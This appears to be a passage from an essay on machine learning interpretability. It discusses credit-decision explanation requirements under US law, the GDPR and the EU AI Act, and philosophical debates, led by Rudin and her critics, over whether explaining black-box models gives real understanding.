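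A companion study from Goodfire provides some further support. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that, in this study, removing the weakest 92% of a model's neuron activations raised its prediction error by 2.9%. This suggests that few neurons matter much for any one token. But Bushnaq's argument about prediction error implies that we would need to know how much ability the 2.9% represents before calling the loss small.

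Cammarata's findings are compatible with the evidence that single weights in dense models are hard to explain, because a neuron can have a clear overall function even if many of its connections do not. If he is right, researchers can assign credit directly to neurons and avoid the errors that come with a replacement network. Parsimony would still be a problem, because Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons. At one minute each, a person would need almost 14 working years to read their descriptions. Cammarata proposes using AI agents to run the experiments at scale. The agents could compile the descriptions much faster than people could, but there would still be too many for anyone to keep in mind.

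## What the law requires to be explained

A lender that refuses an applicant may have a legal duty to explain why, whatever kind of model it uses. US credit law requires a short list of reasons, which resembles an attribution. European data protection law requires an account of how the lender reached the decision. The EU's AI Act adds duties towards the organisations that use an AI system and towards the people affected by it. None of these laws names an attribution method or limits the size of a model.

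### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out lenders' duties under the Act. Section 1002.9 of the regulation requires a lender that refuses an application to either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them within 60 days. The statement must include the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

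The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues the regulation. Under its official interpretation in *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one, such as the age of a car, that the applicant may not see as relevant to repaying a loan. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

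The interpretation describes two ways to select reasons from a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. In the three-weight formula from the beginning, the pass mark was 60 and the applicant scored 47. Suppose applicants who only just pass average 36,000 in income, two late payments and seven years in their job.

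| | Income | Late payments | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant's points | 35 | −30 | 12 |
| Compared with all applicants | −5 | −20 | +2 |
| Compared with applicants who only just passed | −1 | −10 | −2 |

Late payments are the main reason in both comparisons. The second reason is income in one comparison and years in the job in the other, although the applicant's six years in the job counted in their favour in the first. Both lists are lawful. They differ because they use different references, just as attributions differ when they use different baselines. Because the formula is additive, the comparison with all applicants gives the same numbers as marginal SHAP.

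A model that averages a thousand trees does not assign separate points to each factor. A lender that uses such a model can compute SHAP scores for the refused applicant, pick the features that lowered the prediction most, and translate them into phrases such as "number of late payments". The CFPB accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes. It does not mention SHAP, and it is unclear how to test for similarity when the model has no factor points.

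The choice of value function could matter legally. Conditional SHAP can credit a feature the model does not use, but the interpretation allows only reasons that relate to factors actually scored. Marginal SHAP avoids this problem, but averaging its scores over retrained models could reintroduce it.

When features are correlated, retraining can change which of them the model relies on, so a stated reason can be accurate but arbitrary. Regulation B concerns the model that the lender used. If that model relies on bonus, "bonus" is the correct reason, even if another training run would have made it "salary". A lender could add the two features' scores and report "income", which would be more stable but less specific.

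An accurate reason may also mislead the applicant, because the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. For example, the CFPB allows a notice to say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Lender B's points for income peak at 30,000, and an applicant who earns 60,000 gets 5 points fewer than average, so the notice might list "income". Most people would conclude that they earn too little, when a lower income would have given them more points.

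A faithful attribution list can therefore satisfy Regulation B. Giving the applicant a small model would not be enough, because they would still have to work out which factors were the principal reasons. But a scorecard makes those reasons easy to derive and check.

The interpretation has a different rule for automatic refusals. If a lender refuses everyone who has been bankrupt, it must name the bankruptcy, whatever else is in the applicant's record. The bankruptcy is close to a sufficient reason, since it alone guarantees the refusal.

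### The withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

The CFPB (2022) once addressed black-box models directly, stating in a press release on its Circular 2022-03 that lenders must give specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains that the requirement covered models too complex for the lender itself to identify the reasons accurately. A second CFPB circular (2023) concerned whether lenders that use AI could pick reasons from the checklist on the agency's sample forms when none fitted.

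The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes the notice, in which the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it should not enforce or rely on the guidance during its review.

The withdrawal removed an explicit warning to lenders that complexity is no excuse, but it left the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation in place. The interpretation still requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for complex models, so a lender that ticks an inaccurate reason on a form still breaks the rule.

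### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A person subject to such a decision can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h).

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

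An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive something close to the whole model: her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list, but held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let people contest the decision. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is therefore not enough. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used, however complex the calculation.

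The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The applicant who scored 47, for example, might be told, "You would have received the loan with an income of 48,000, or with one late payment instead of three." Any lender that can run its model can produce such statements, even if the model is a black box.

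An attribution list alone seems insufficient. It can show which data counted, but SHAP scores don't reliably show what a change in the data would do, as the example of lenders A and B showed. A small model comes closer, because it describes the procedure and lets the applicant test changes. The judges rejected only a "complex" formula, which leaves open whether a formula with three weights would be enough. It probably would be if a sentence explained each weight, but some applicants might still find a bare formula hard to understand.

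The words "actually applied" also matter for surrogates, because a surrogate could describe a procedure that the lender never applied. The Court did not discuss surrogates, but it required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the difference between the profile that led to the refusal and the favourable result it had sent the customer.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company must show the information it claims is protected to the competent authority or court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that, as a general rule, denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, so a secret three-line formula is not automatically exempt.

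The judgment does not require disclosure of the full formula or the algorithm, and it does not accept a complex formula as a sufficient answer. Some commentary goes further, including the law firm Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025), which reads the judgment as requiring detailed information on "the data and formulas".

### Information for organisations that use high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by purpose, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Others are products, or safety components of products, that fall under the laws listed in Annex I.

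The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

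A small model or an attribution tool could help meet Article 13, but neither is mandatory, and neither would be enough without the rest of the instructions. A bank that buys a scorecard still needs to know how accurate it is and for whom. If the system displays SHAP scores, the bank also needs to know the baseline and the value function, both on Sarpong and Commey's checklist. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* recommends explainability techniques as a way to comply, but this is the institute's reading, and Article 13 does not prescribe any technique.

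Providers do not have to comply with Article 13 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which include that article. These sections will apply from December 2, 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to those covered by Annex I.

### Explanations for people affected by high-risk AI

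According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the article lets a person affected by certain decisions ask the deployer to explain clearly what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, apart from those for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

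Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. It could cover a loan officer's decision based on both a model's score and an interview. A faithful list of the most important features might include the main elements of such a decision. But neither a list nor a small model shows whether the officer followed the score, overruled it or barely looked at it. The deployer has to add that information, so neither criterion is enough by itself.

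The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX, so the general starting date of August 2, 2026 applies and the right formally exists in December 2026. In practice it may not yet help many people, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among the postponed sections. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before those sections start to apply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this also exempts a credit model in use today from Article 86, unless the lender significantly redesigns it after December 2, 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A court could read these provisions differently, since they seem to leave a right that is in force with almost nothing to apply to.

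Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. A contribution from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may have limited practical impact because the GDPR still overshadows it. The European consumer organisation BEUC is more hopeful. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that courts should interpret Article 86 in the light of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and calls for official guidelines.

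BEUC also wants explanations to help people recognise violations of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of effective human oversight. This demand goes well beyond the wording of Article 86, and neither an attribution list nor a small model would meet it. Even an applicant who knew every weight in the lender's formula could not tell from it which borrowers were missing from the training data.

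National courts have already asked the Court of Justice what Article 86 requires. In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a Bulgarian court asked whether the article entitles a phone customer to know how, and from which parameters, a company's software produced their invoices. EU Law Radar reports that another question, in Case C-245/25, is whether the right is satisfied if an expert has used professional skill and experience to verify the algorithm's result. If so, a person could receive an expert's assurance that the result was correct without learning how the algorithm produced it.

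## The dispute over which kind of understanding matters

US and EU law allow a lender to use a black box as long as it can give the required reasons or information. Rudin considers such rules too lenient for high-stakes decisions and suggests that, for some of them, no one should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her argument has become the main reference point in a wider dispute over whether people need to understand single decisions, whole models, or neither.

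*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps. One believes that people can explain only models designed to be explainable, and the other believes that people can explain black boxes too. The camps disagree mainly about how to make sure that an explanation is true of the model.

### From "not identical" to "not adequate"

Rudin argues that people can't rely on an explanation of a black box, because the explanation must differ from the black box somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. If people can't tell which cases those are, she says, they can't trust either the explanation or the black box.

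But an explanation that differs from the model can still be good enough if people know where it differs. Suppose a lender's surrogate tree agrees with its thousand-tree model on 9,000 of 10,000 applicants. The lender can run both models to find the other 1,000 and withhold their explanations. Leaving those applicants without an explanation is a real gap, but no applicant gets one that contradicts the decision.

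This check can't show whether the surrogate uses the same features as the black box for the other 9,000 applicants. Rudin considers this possible mismatch the more important problem, and she thinks it misled ProPublica. Its reporters fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may not use race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

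But not every explanation is a second model. In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) describe statements about what would change a prediction as truthful but partial. Whether a partial or simplified account is adequate depends on its use. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) consider simplified models useful for teaching trained professionals to predict what a complex system will decide and how it might fail.

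Rudin doubts that statements about which changes would alter a decision are enough when the stakes are high. A lender might tell an applicant that they would be approved if they reduced their debt by $5,000 and increased their savings by half, or if they found a job that pays $500 more a week. Both statements may be true, but the lender doesn't know which change is easier for this applicant, who may not know either until they try.

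So one such statement is not enough. With the three-weight formula, the applicant who scored 47 can work out every way to gain the missing 13 points. For example, once one late payment drops off the record, another 3,000 in income is enough. A lender with a black-box model could offer much the same by letting applicants enter different values and see the result. Applicants would depend on the lender to provide the tool, but not on an inaccurate explanation.

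Some of Rudin's other arguments favour small models even if people can explain large ones. For example, if people fill in 1% of the entries on the long COMPAS questionnaire incorrectly, about 73% of the questionnaires will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a rule list with three features.

Rudin also notes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime and that many judges may not know this. A published list of inputs would tell them, so this is an argument against secrecy, not against the model's size. She thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it.

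Rudin's proposed rule would be hard to enforce. Someone would have to decide which models count as interpretable, and she says the definition must vary between domains. Someone would also have to search for an interpretable model, and a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. They would then have to try such methods, and others could judge whether the difference in accuracy justifies using the black box.

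### Explaining interpretable models

Rudin's idea of an interpretable model is broader than parsimony. She describes a lending model that could contain hundreds of refusal rules, such as "at least four bad past trades" (credit accounts that went badly) or "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". Nobody could keep them all in mind, but any one rule that matches an applicant is a sufficient reason for a refusal, so it is enough to explain the decision.

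This brings her close to some of her critics. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) argue that interpretable models also need to be explained. They consider cases in which a decision-maker wants to know, without superfluous information, why a model made one prediction or did not make another. A readable model doesn't automatically provide such an explanation, since a path through a decision tree can contain many unneeded conditions. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes rule lists and rule sets as at least as problematic as trees.

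The questions "why?" and "why not?" can need different answers even in Rudin's example. Suppose an applicant matches both of the rules quoted above, and the lender mentions only the one about delinquency. That rule fully explains the refusal. But if the applicant clears the delinquency and reapplies, the lender will refuse again because of the four bad trades. To explain why it did not approve the loan, the lender has to name changes that would stop every matching rule from applying.

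A program can compute an explanation exactly from a readable model's rules. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's argument is therefore a reason to add computed explanations to such models. Rudin could accept that addition, but the argument refutes the idea that a readable model needs no further explanation.

People can also misread a transparent model. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which people shown a decision tree tended to pick the feature in its first question as the most important. Suppose a lender uses a tree whose first question is whether an applicant is over 40. The lender then refuses older applicants with more than two late payments and younger ones with more than three. Age comes first in the tree, but it changes the decision only for people with exactly three late payments. Sokol and Vogt conclude that transparency is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient.

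### Simplicity in medicine

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes Rudin's side with reservations. He starts from two things medicine needs from a model, which are reliable performance in new hospitals and good decisions by doctors who use it. He distinguishes two kinds of interpretability by design. The strong kind uses simple models such as regressions and decision trees, while the moderate kind typically builds readable parts into a neural network. He doubts that the strong kind can match neural networks on tasks such as reading medical images and considers the moderate kind more promising.

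His main example is a network that estimates whether a breast lesion is malignant. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions in some of the training images, and the network learned typical examples, called prototypes. For a new image, it highlights a region and compares it with the prototypes. An ordinary saliency map shows doctors where to look but not what to look for. In an extreme case Rudin gives, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were nearly identical for the same photograph of a dog.

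The network's AUC was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists. Grote notes that it is unclear how an unconstrained network would compare, or whether doctors make fewer mistakes with the prototypes.

He also asks whether it matters if a map is part of the network's last layers or added afterwards. It does in one respect. The prototype networks that Rudin describes base their predictions on a weighted sum of similarities to the prototypes, so changing the similarities can change the prediction, while replacing a map added afterwards can't. But a doctor can read only this last step. A large network still computes the similarities, and the doctor can't see why it judged two lesions to be alike.

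Some philosophers, including Alex John London, think medicine can do without interpretable models. They argue that doctors prescribe drugs nobody fully understands, relying on clinical trials that show the drugs work, and that hospitals could test models the same way. Grote replies that the results of drug trials carry over to new settings more easily than the results of tests on models. One model for diagnosing eye disease outperformed specialists during its development but could not grade many of the images from a Thai hospital with poor lighting.

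An interpretable model might also have struggled with dark photographs, so this example supports local testing more than interpretability. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance elsewhere. Models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays are a stronger example for him. Many of them relied on text markers or the position of the patient's shoulders, and developers could notice this only by finding out what the models used.

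### Whether the goals require understanding at all

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. If they treat the lack of interpretability as the problem, they may overlook other ways to reach those goals. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing her argument, quotes her comparison with a person who explains an answer by describing how their neurons fire, which might be true but would not justify the answer.

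Her approach works well for some goals. An auditor can test how a lender's model treats men and women without understanding the model. The auditor can change the sex on each application and run the model again to see whether its decisions change, or compare how often the lender refuses men and women who would have repaid.

But someone has to think of a test before running it, and the pneumonia researchers, for example, did not know about the chest-pain pattern until they saw the additive model's plots. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, reply to Krishnan that interpretability, like money, may be useful as a means to many different ends. Their reply seems most convincing for problems that nobody has anticipated. Krishnan herself says she has not made "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

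Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, develop a similar view. They distinguish motivating reasons, which led to a decision, from normative reasons, which justify it. If a letter cites three late payments but the model relied on the applicant's postal code, the letter gives a normative reason at best. They argue that people can trust a model no one can explain, provided that it is reliable and that the way its use distributes benefits and harms is ethically justified.

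Two examples support their claim that trust and understanding don't always go together. People trust paracetamol although scientists don't fully understand how it works. And if a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs disadvantaged people with red sports cars, understanding it would make people trust it less. The second example also supports the opposite conclusion, because people would lose trust in the algorithm only after understanding it well enough to find something unjustifiable.

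Babic and his co-authors also call LIME's output a rationalisation, partly because its weights for one applicant would differ from those for another. That difference alone is weak evidence, because if the points for income rise steeply and then level off, a raise really does affect applicants differently. In an earlier law review article, Babic and Cohen (2024) object more broadly that current explanations often can't guide people's actions, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support judgments such as blame. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) similarly argues that what people want from such a right is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems.

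### What counts as understanding

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable. For example, someone could treat a network as a chain of causes and trace how each number leads to the next. For a network with a billion parameters, this explanation would be complete, but nobody could follow it. Understanding therefore requires more than an explanation, and philosophers of science disagree about what else it requires.

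Räz draws on two proposals. According to Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, people grasp a representation to the extent that they can reason about it, manipulate it or use it to answer what-if questions. Attribution scores can fail this test, since lenders A and B gave the same scores even though a raise would have had opposite effects at the two lenders. The three-weight formula passes easily, and so does a linear model with 500 features. Someone who knows that each late payment lowers the score by 10 points can predict the effect of another without looking at the other 499 weights. This account therefore favours models with separable parts, even if the models are large.

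De Regt and Dieks instead require that people can foresee a model's qualitative consequences without calculating. Plots of an additive model do well by this standard. If the income curve levels off at 40,000, a reader can see that a raise from 60,000 to 70,000 will hardly change the prediction. SHAP scores plotted for many applicants would show the same curve, so attribution can also meet the standard, but not with the scores of a single applicant.

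A model can be tiny and still fail de Regt and Dieks's test. Suppose a lender squares an applicant's income in thousands, divides by 7 and uses the remainder as the score. Incomes of 40,000, 41,000 and 42,000 then score 4, 1 and 0. Anyone can calculate a score, but hardly anyone could predict how a somewhat higher income would change it without doing the calculation.

Neither criterion covers a person who has no attribution scores and no small model but can query a black box as often as they like. They can get an answer to any what-if question. They understand the model if they learn to predict its answers, but if they have to run it again for every new case, they have only learned to operate it.

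Beisbart and Räz also distinguish understanding why something happened from understanding a subject as a whole, which philosophers call objectual understanding. Attribution is meant to provide the first kind and parsimony the second. Attribution can fail to explain a decision, as when it gave an applicant's savings all the credit for a score that the job alone guaranteed. Someone who understands a whole model can usually work out the reasons for any single decision, but knowing the reasons for one decision is rarely enough to understand the model. Räz therefore prefers global understanding to local explanations when other things, such as accuracy, are equal.

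### Two ways of grasping a simple model

Räz concludes that even simplicity comes in more than one kind, because people grasp a linear model from the bottom up and a tree from the top down.

He looks for a mathematical property that all highly interpretable functions share and does not find one. Small trees are generally not linear, and their outputs can jump, or rise and then fall, as a feature increases. The only functions that are both linear functions and small trees are constants, which give every applicant the same score.

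Lipton and Krishnan see such variety as a sign that the concept is unclear. Räz calls it benign and compares it with mathematics, where different theorems need different methods of proof but people can still check each proof. The comparison is only partly convincing, because all proofs must meet the same standard, that each step follows from what came before, and Räz offers no such standard for interpretability. The what-if test might provide one, since a reader can work out the effect of a change from either a formula or a small tree, though in different ways.

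If Räz is right, counting the parts of two models can't show which is easier to understand. Someone reading a formula with five weights may know that another late payment lowers everyone's score by 10 points, while someone reading a tree with five leaves knows which groups the lender refuses. The interviews by Bin Rawshan and colleagues fit this view, since students remembered weights and trees differently.

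### Four people with different questions

Some researchers conclude that the right kind of understanding depends on who wants it and why. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) recommends asking to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is. *Explanation for Whom?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, begins with a developer and a regulator who read the same attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything. Faithfulness, sparsity and stability describe how the plot relates to the model, but they are little help in judging whether it answers a particular reader's question.

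The paper finds the same problem in an older theory, the deductive-nomological account, which holds that people explain an event by deriving it from general laws and particular facts. Such a derivation can be correct and still not answer the question someone asked. "Why did the lender refuse me?" might mean "instead of approving me" or "when it approved my colleague, who earns the same". Income may help answer the first question, but in an additive model it can't help answer the second.

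A refused applicant needs to work out whether the decision rests on a mistake and what would change it. Suppose the bank recorded one of the applicant's three late payments in error. Correcting it raises the score from 47 to 57, which is still too low. Correcting two such errors would raise it to 67, and the applicant would get the loan. An attribution list shows which record to check first, but the applicant needs the weight on late payments or a new calculation to know whether a correction would be enough.

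A developer needs to infer where the model will fail. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. She accepts that an explanation of a black box could have revealed this. A developer who suspects such an error can erase the word and run the model again, so a misleading attribution may only waste some time. Attribution therefore suits developers better than applicants, who usually can't check it.

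An auditor needs to draw conclusions about all applicants, including future ones. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that safety requires insight into how a system works as a whole, which explanations of particular cases usually can't provide. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 randomly chosen refusals and finds none that depended on the applicant's sex. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of all refusals could still depend on it. With the three-weight formula, the auditor can see from the formula itself that no refusal depends on sex.

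A scientist needs to infer something about the world. An exact SHAP score and the curve of an additive model would both correctly show that asthma lowers the model's predicted risk of death from pneumonia, but a scientist who concluded that asthma protects patients would be wrong.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that scientific understanding is limited more by uncertainty about how a model relates to its subject than by ignorance of how the model works. As Beisbart and Räz report, she thinks a network that identifies melanoma could improve scientists' understanding of the disease if enough evidence links the network to the disease. De Regt and Dieks, by contrast, require the means of understanding to be intelligible. The asthma case gives some support to both views. A readable model revealed the strange pattern, but the researchers needed to know how hospitals treated patients with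 asthma to explain it.

### Whether this makes explanation too relative

If the quality of an explanation depends on who asks for it, a lender might seem free to count anything applicants accept as an explanation. It could also choose to answer only the easy questions.

Murdoch and colleagues offer a reply to the first worry. They separate an explanation's descriptive accuracy from its relevance, and judge only relevance relative to a human audience. The question being asked determines which facts are relevant, but it doesn't change the facts. The three late payments lower the score by 20 points under one comparison and by 10 under the other, and both figures are correct. But an explanation that cited a reason the model did not use would be false for every audience, even if it satisfied the applicant.

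Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg take a similar position in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. They regard explanations as statistics of complicated functions and ask researchers to say how each one relates to an intuitive question. The mean and the median of the same incomes can differ even though both are objective, but a reader has to know which one they are looking at.

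The second worry is harder to answer. *Explanation for Whom?* proposes "hospitality", meaning that a record of each decision would give a labelled answer to each of several legitimate questions and show where the answers differ, instead of merging them into one verdict. The lender's record could give the main reasons for a rejection relative to both all applicants and those who only just passed. It would also state what changes would have led to approval.

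Someone still has to decide which questions are legitimate, and if only the lender can run the model, the lender may end up deciding. A small published model reduces this problem because people can ask their own questions without permission, though they need the skill to do so or help from someone who has it. Grote makes the same point about patients. He thinks doctors should interpret a model's explanations so that patients don't have to.
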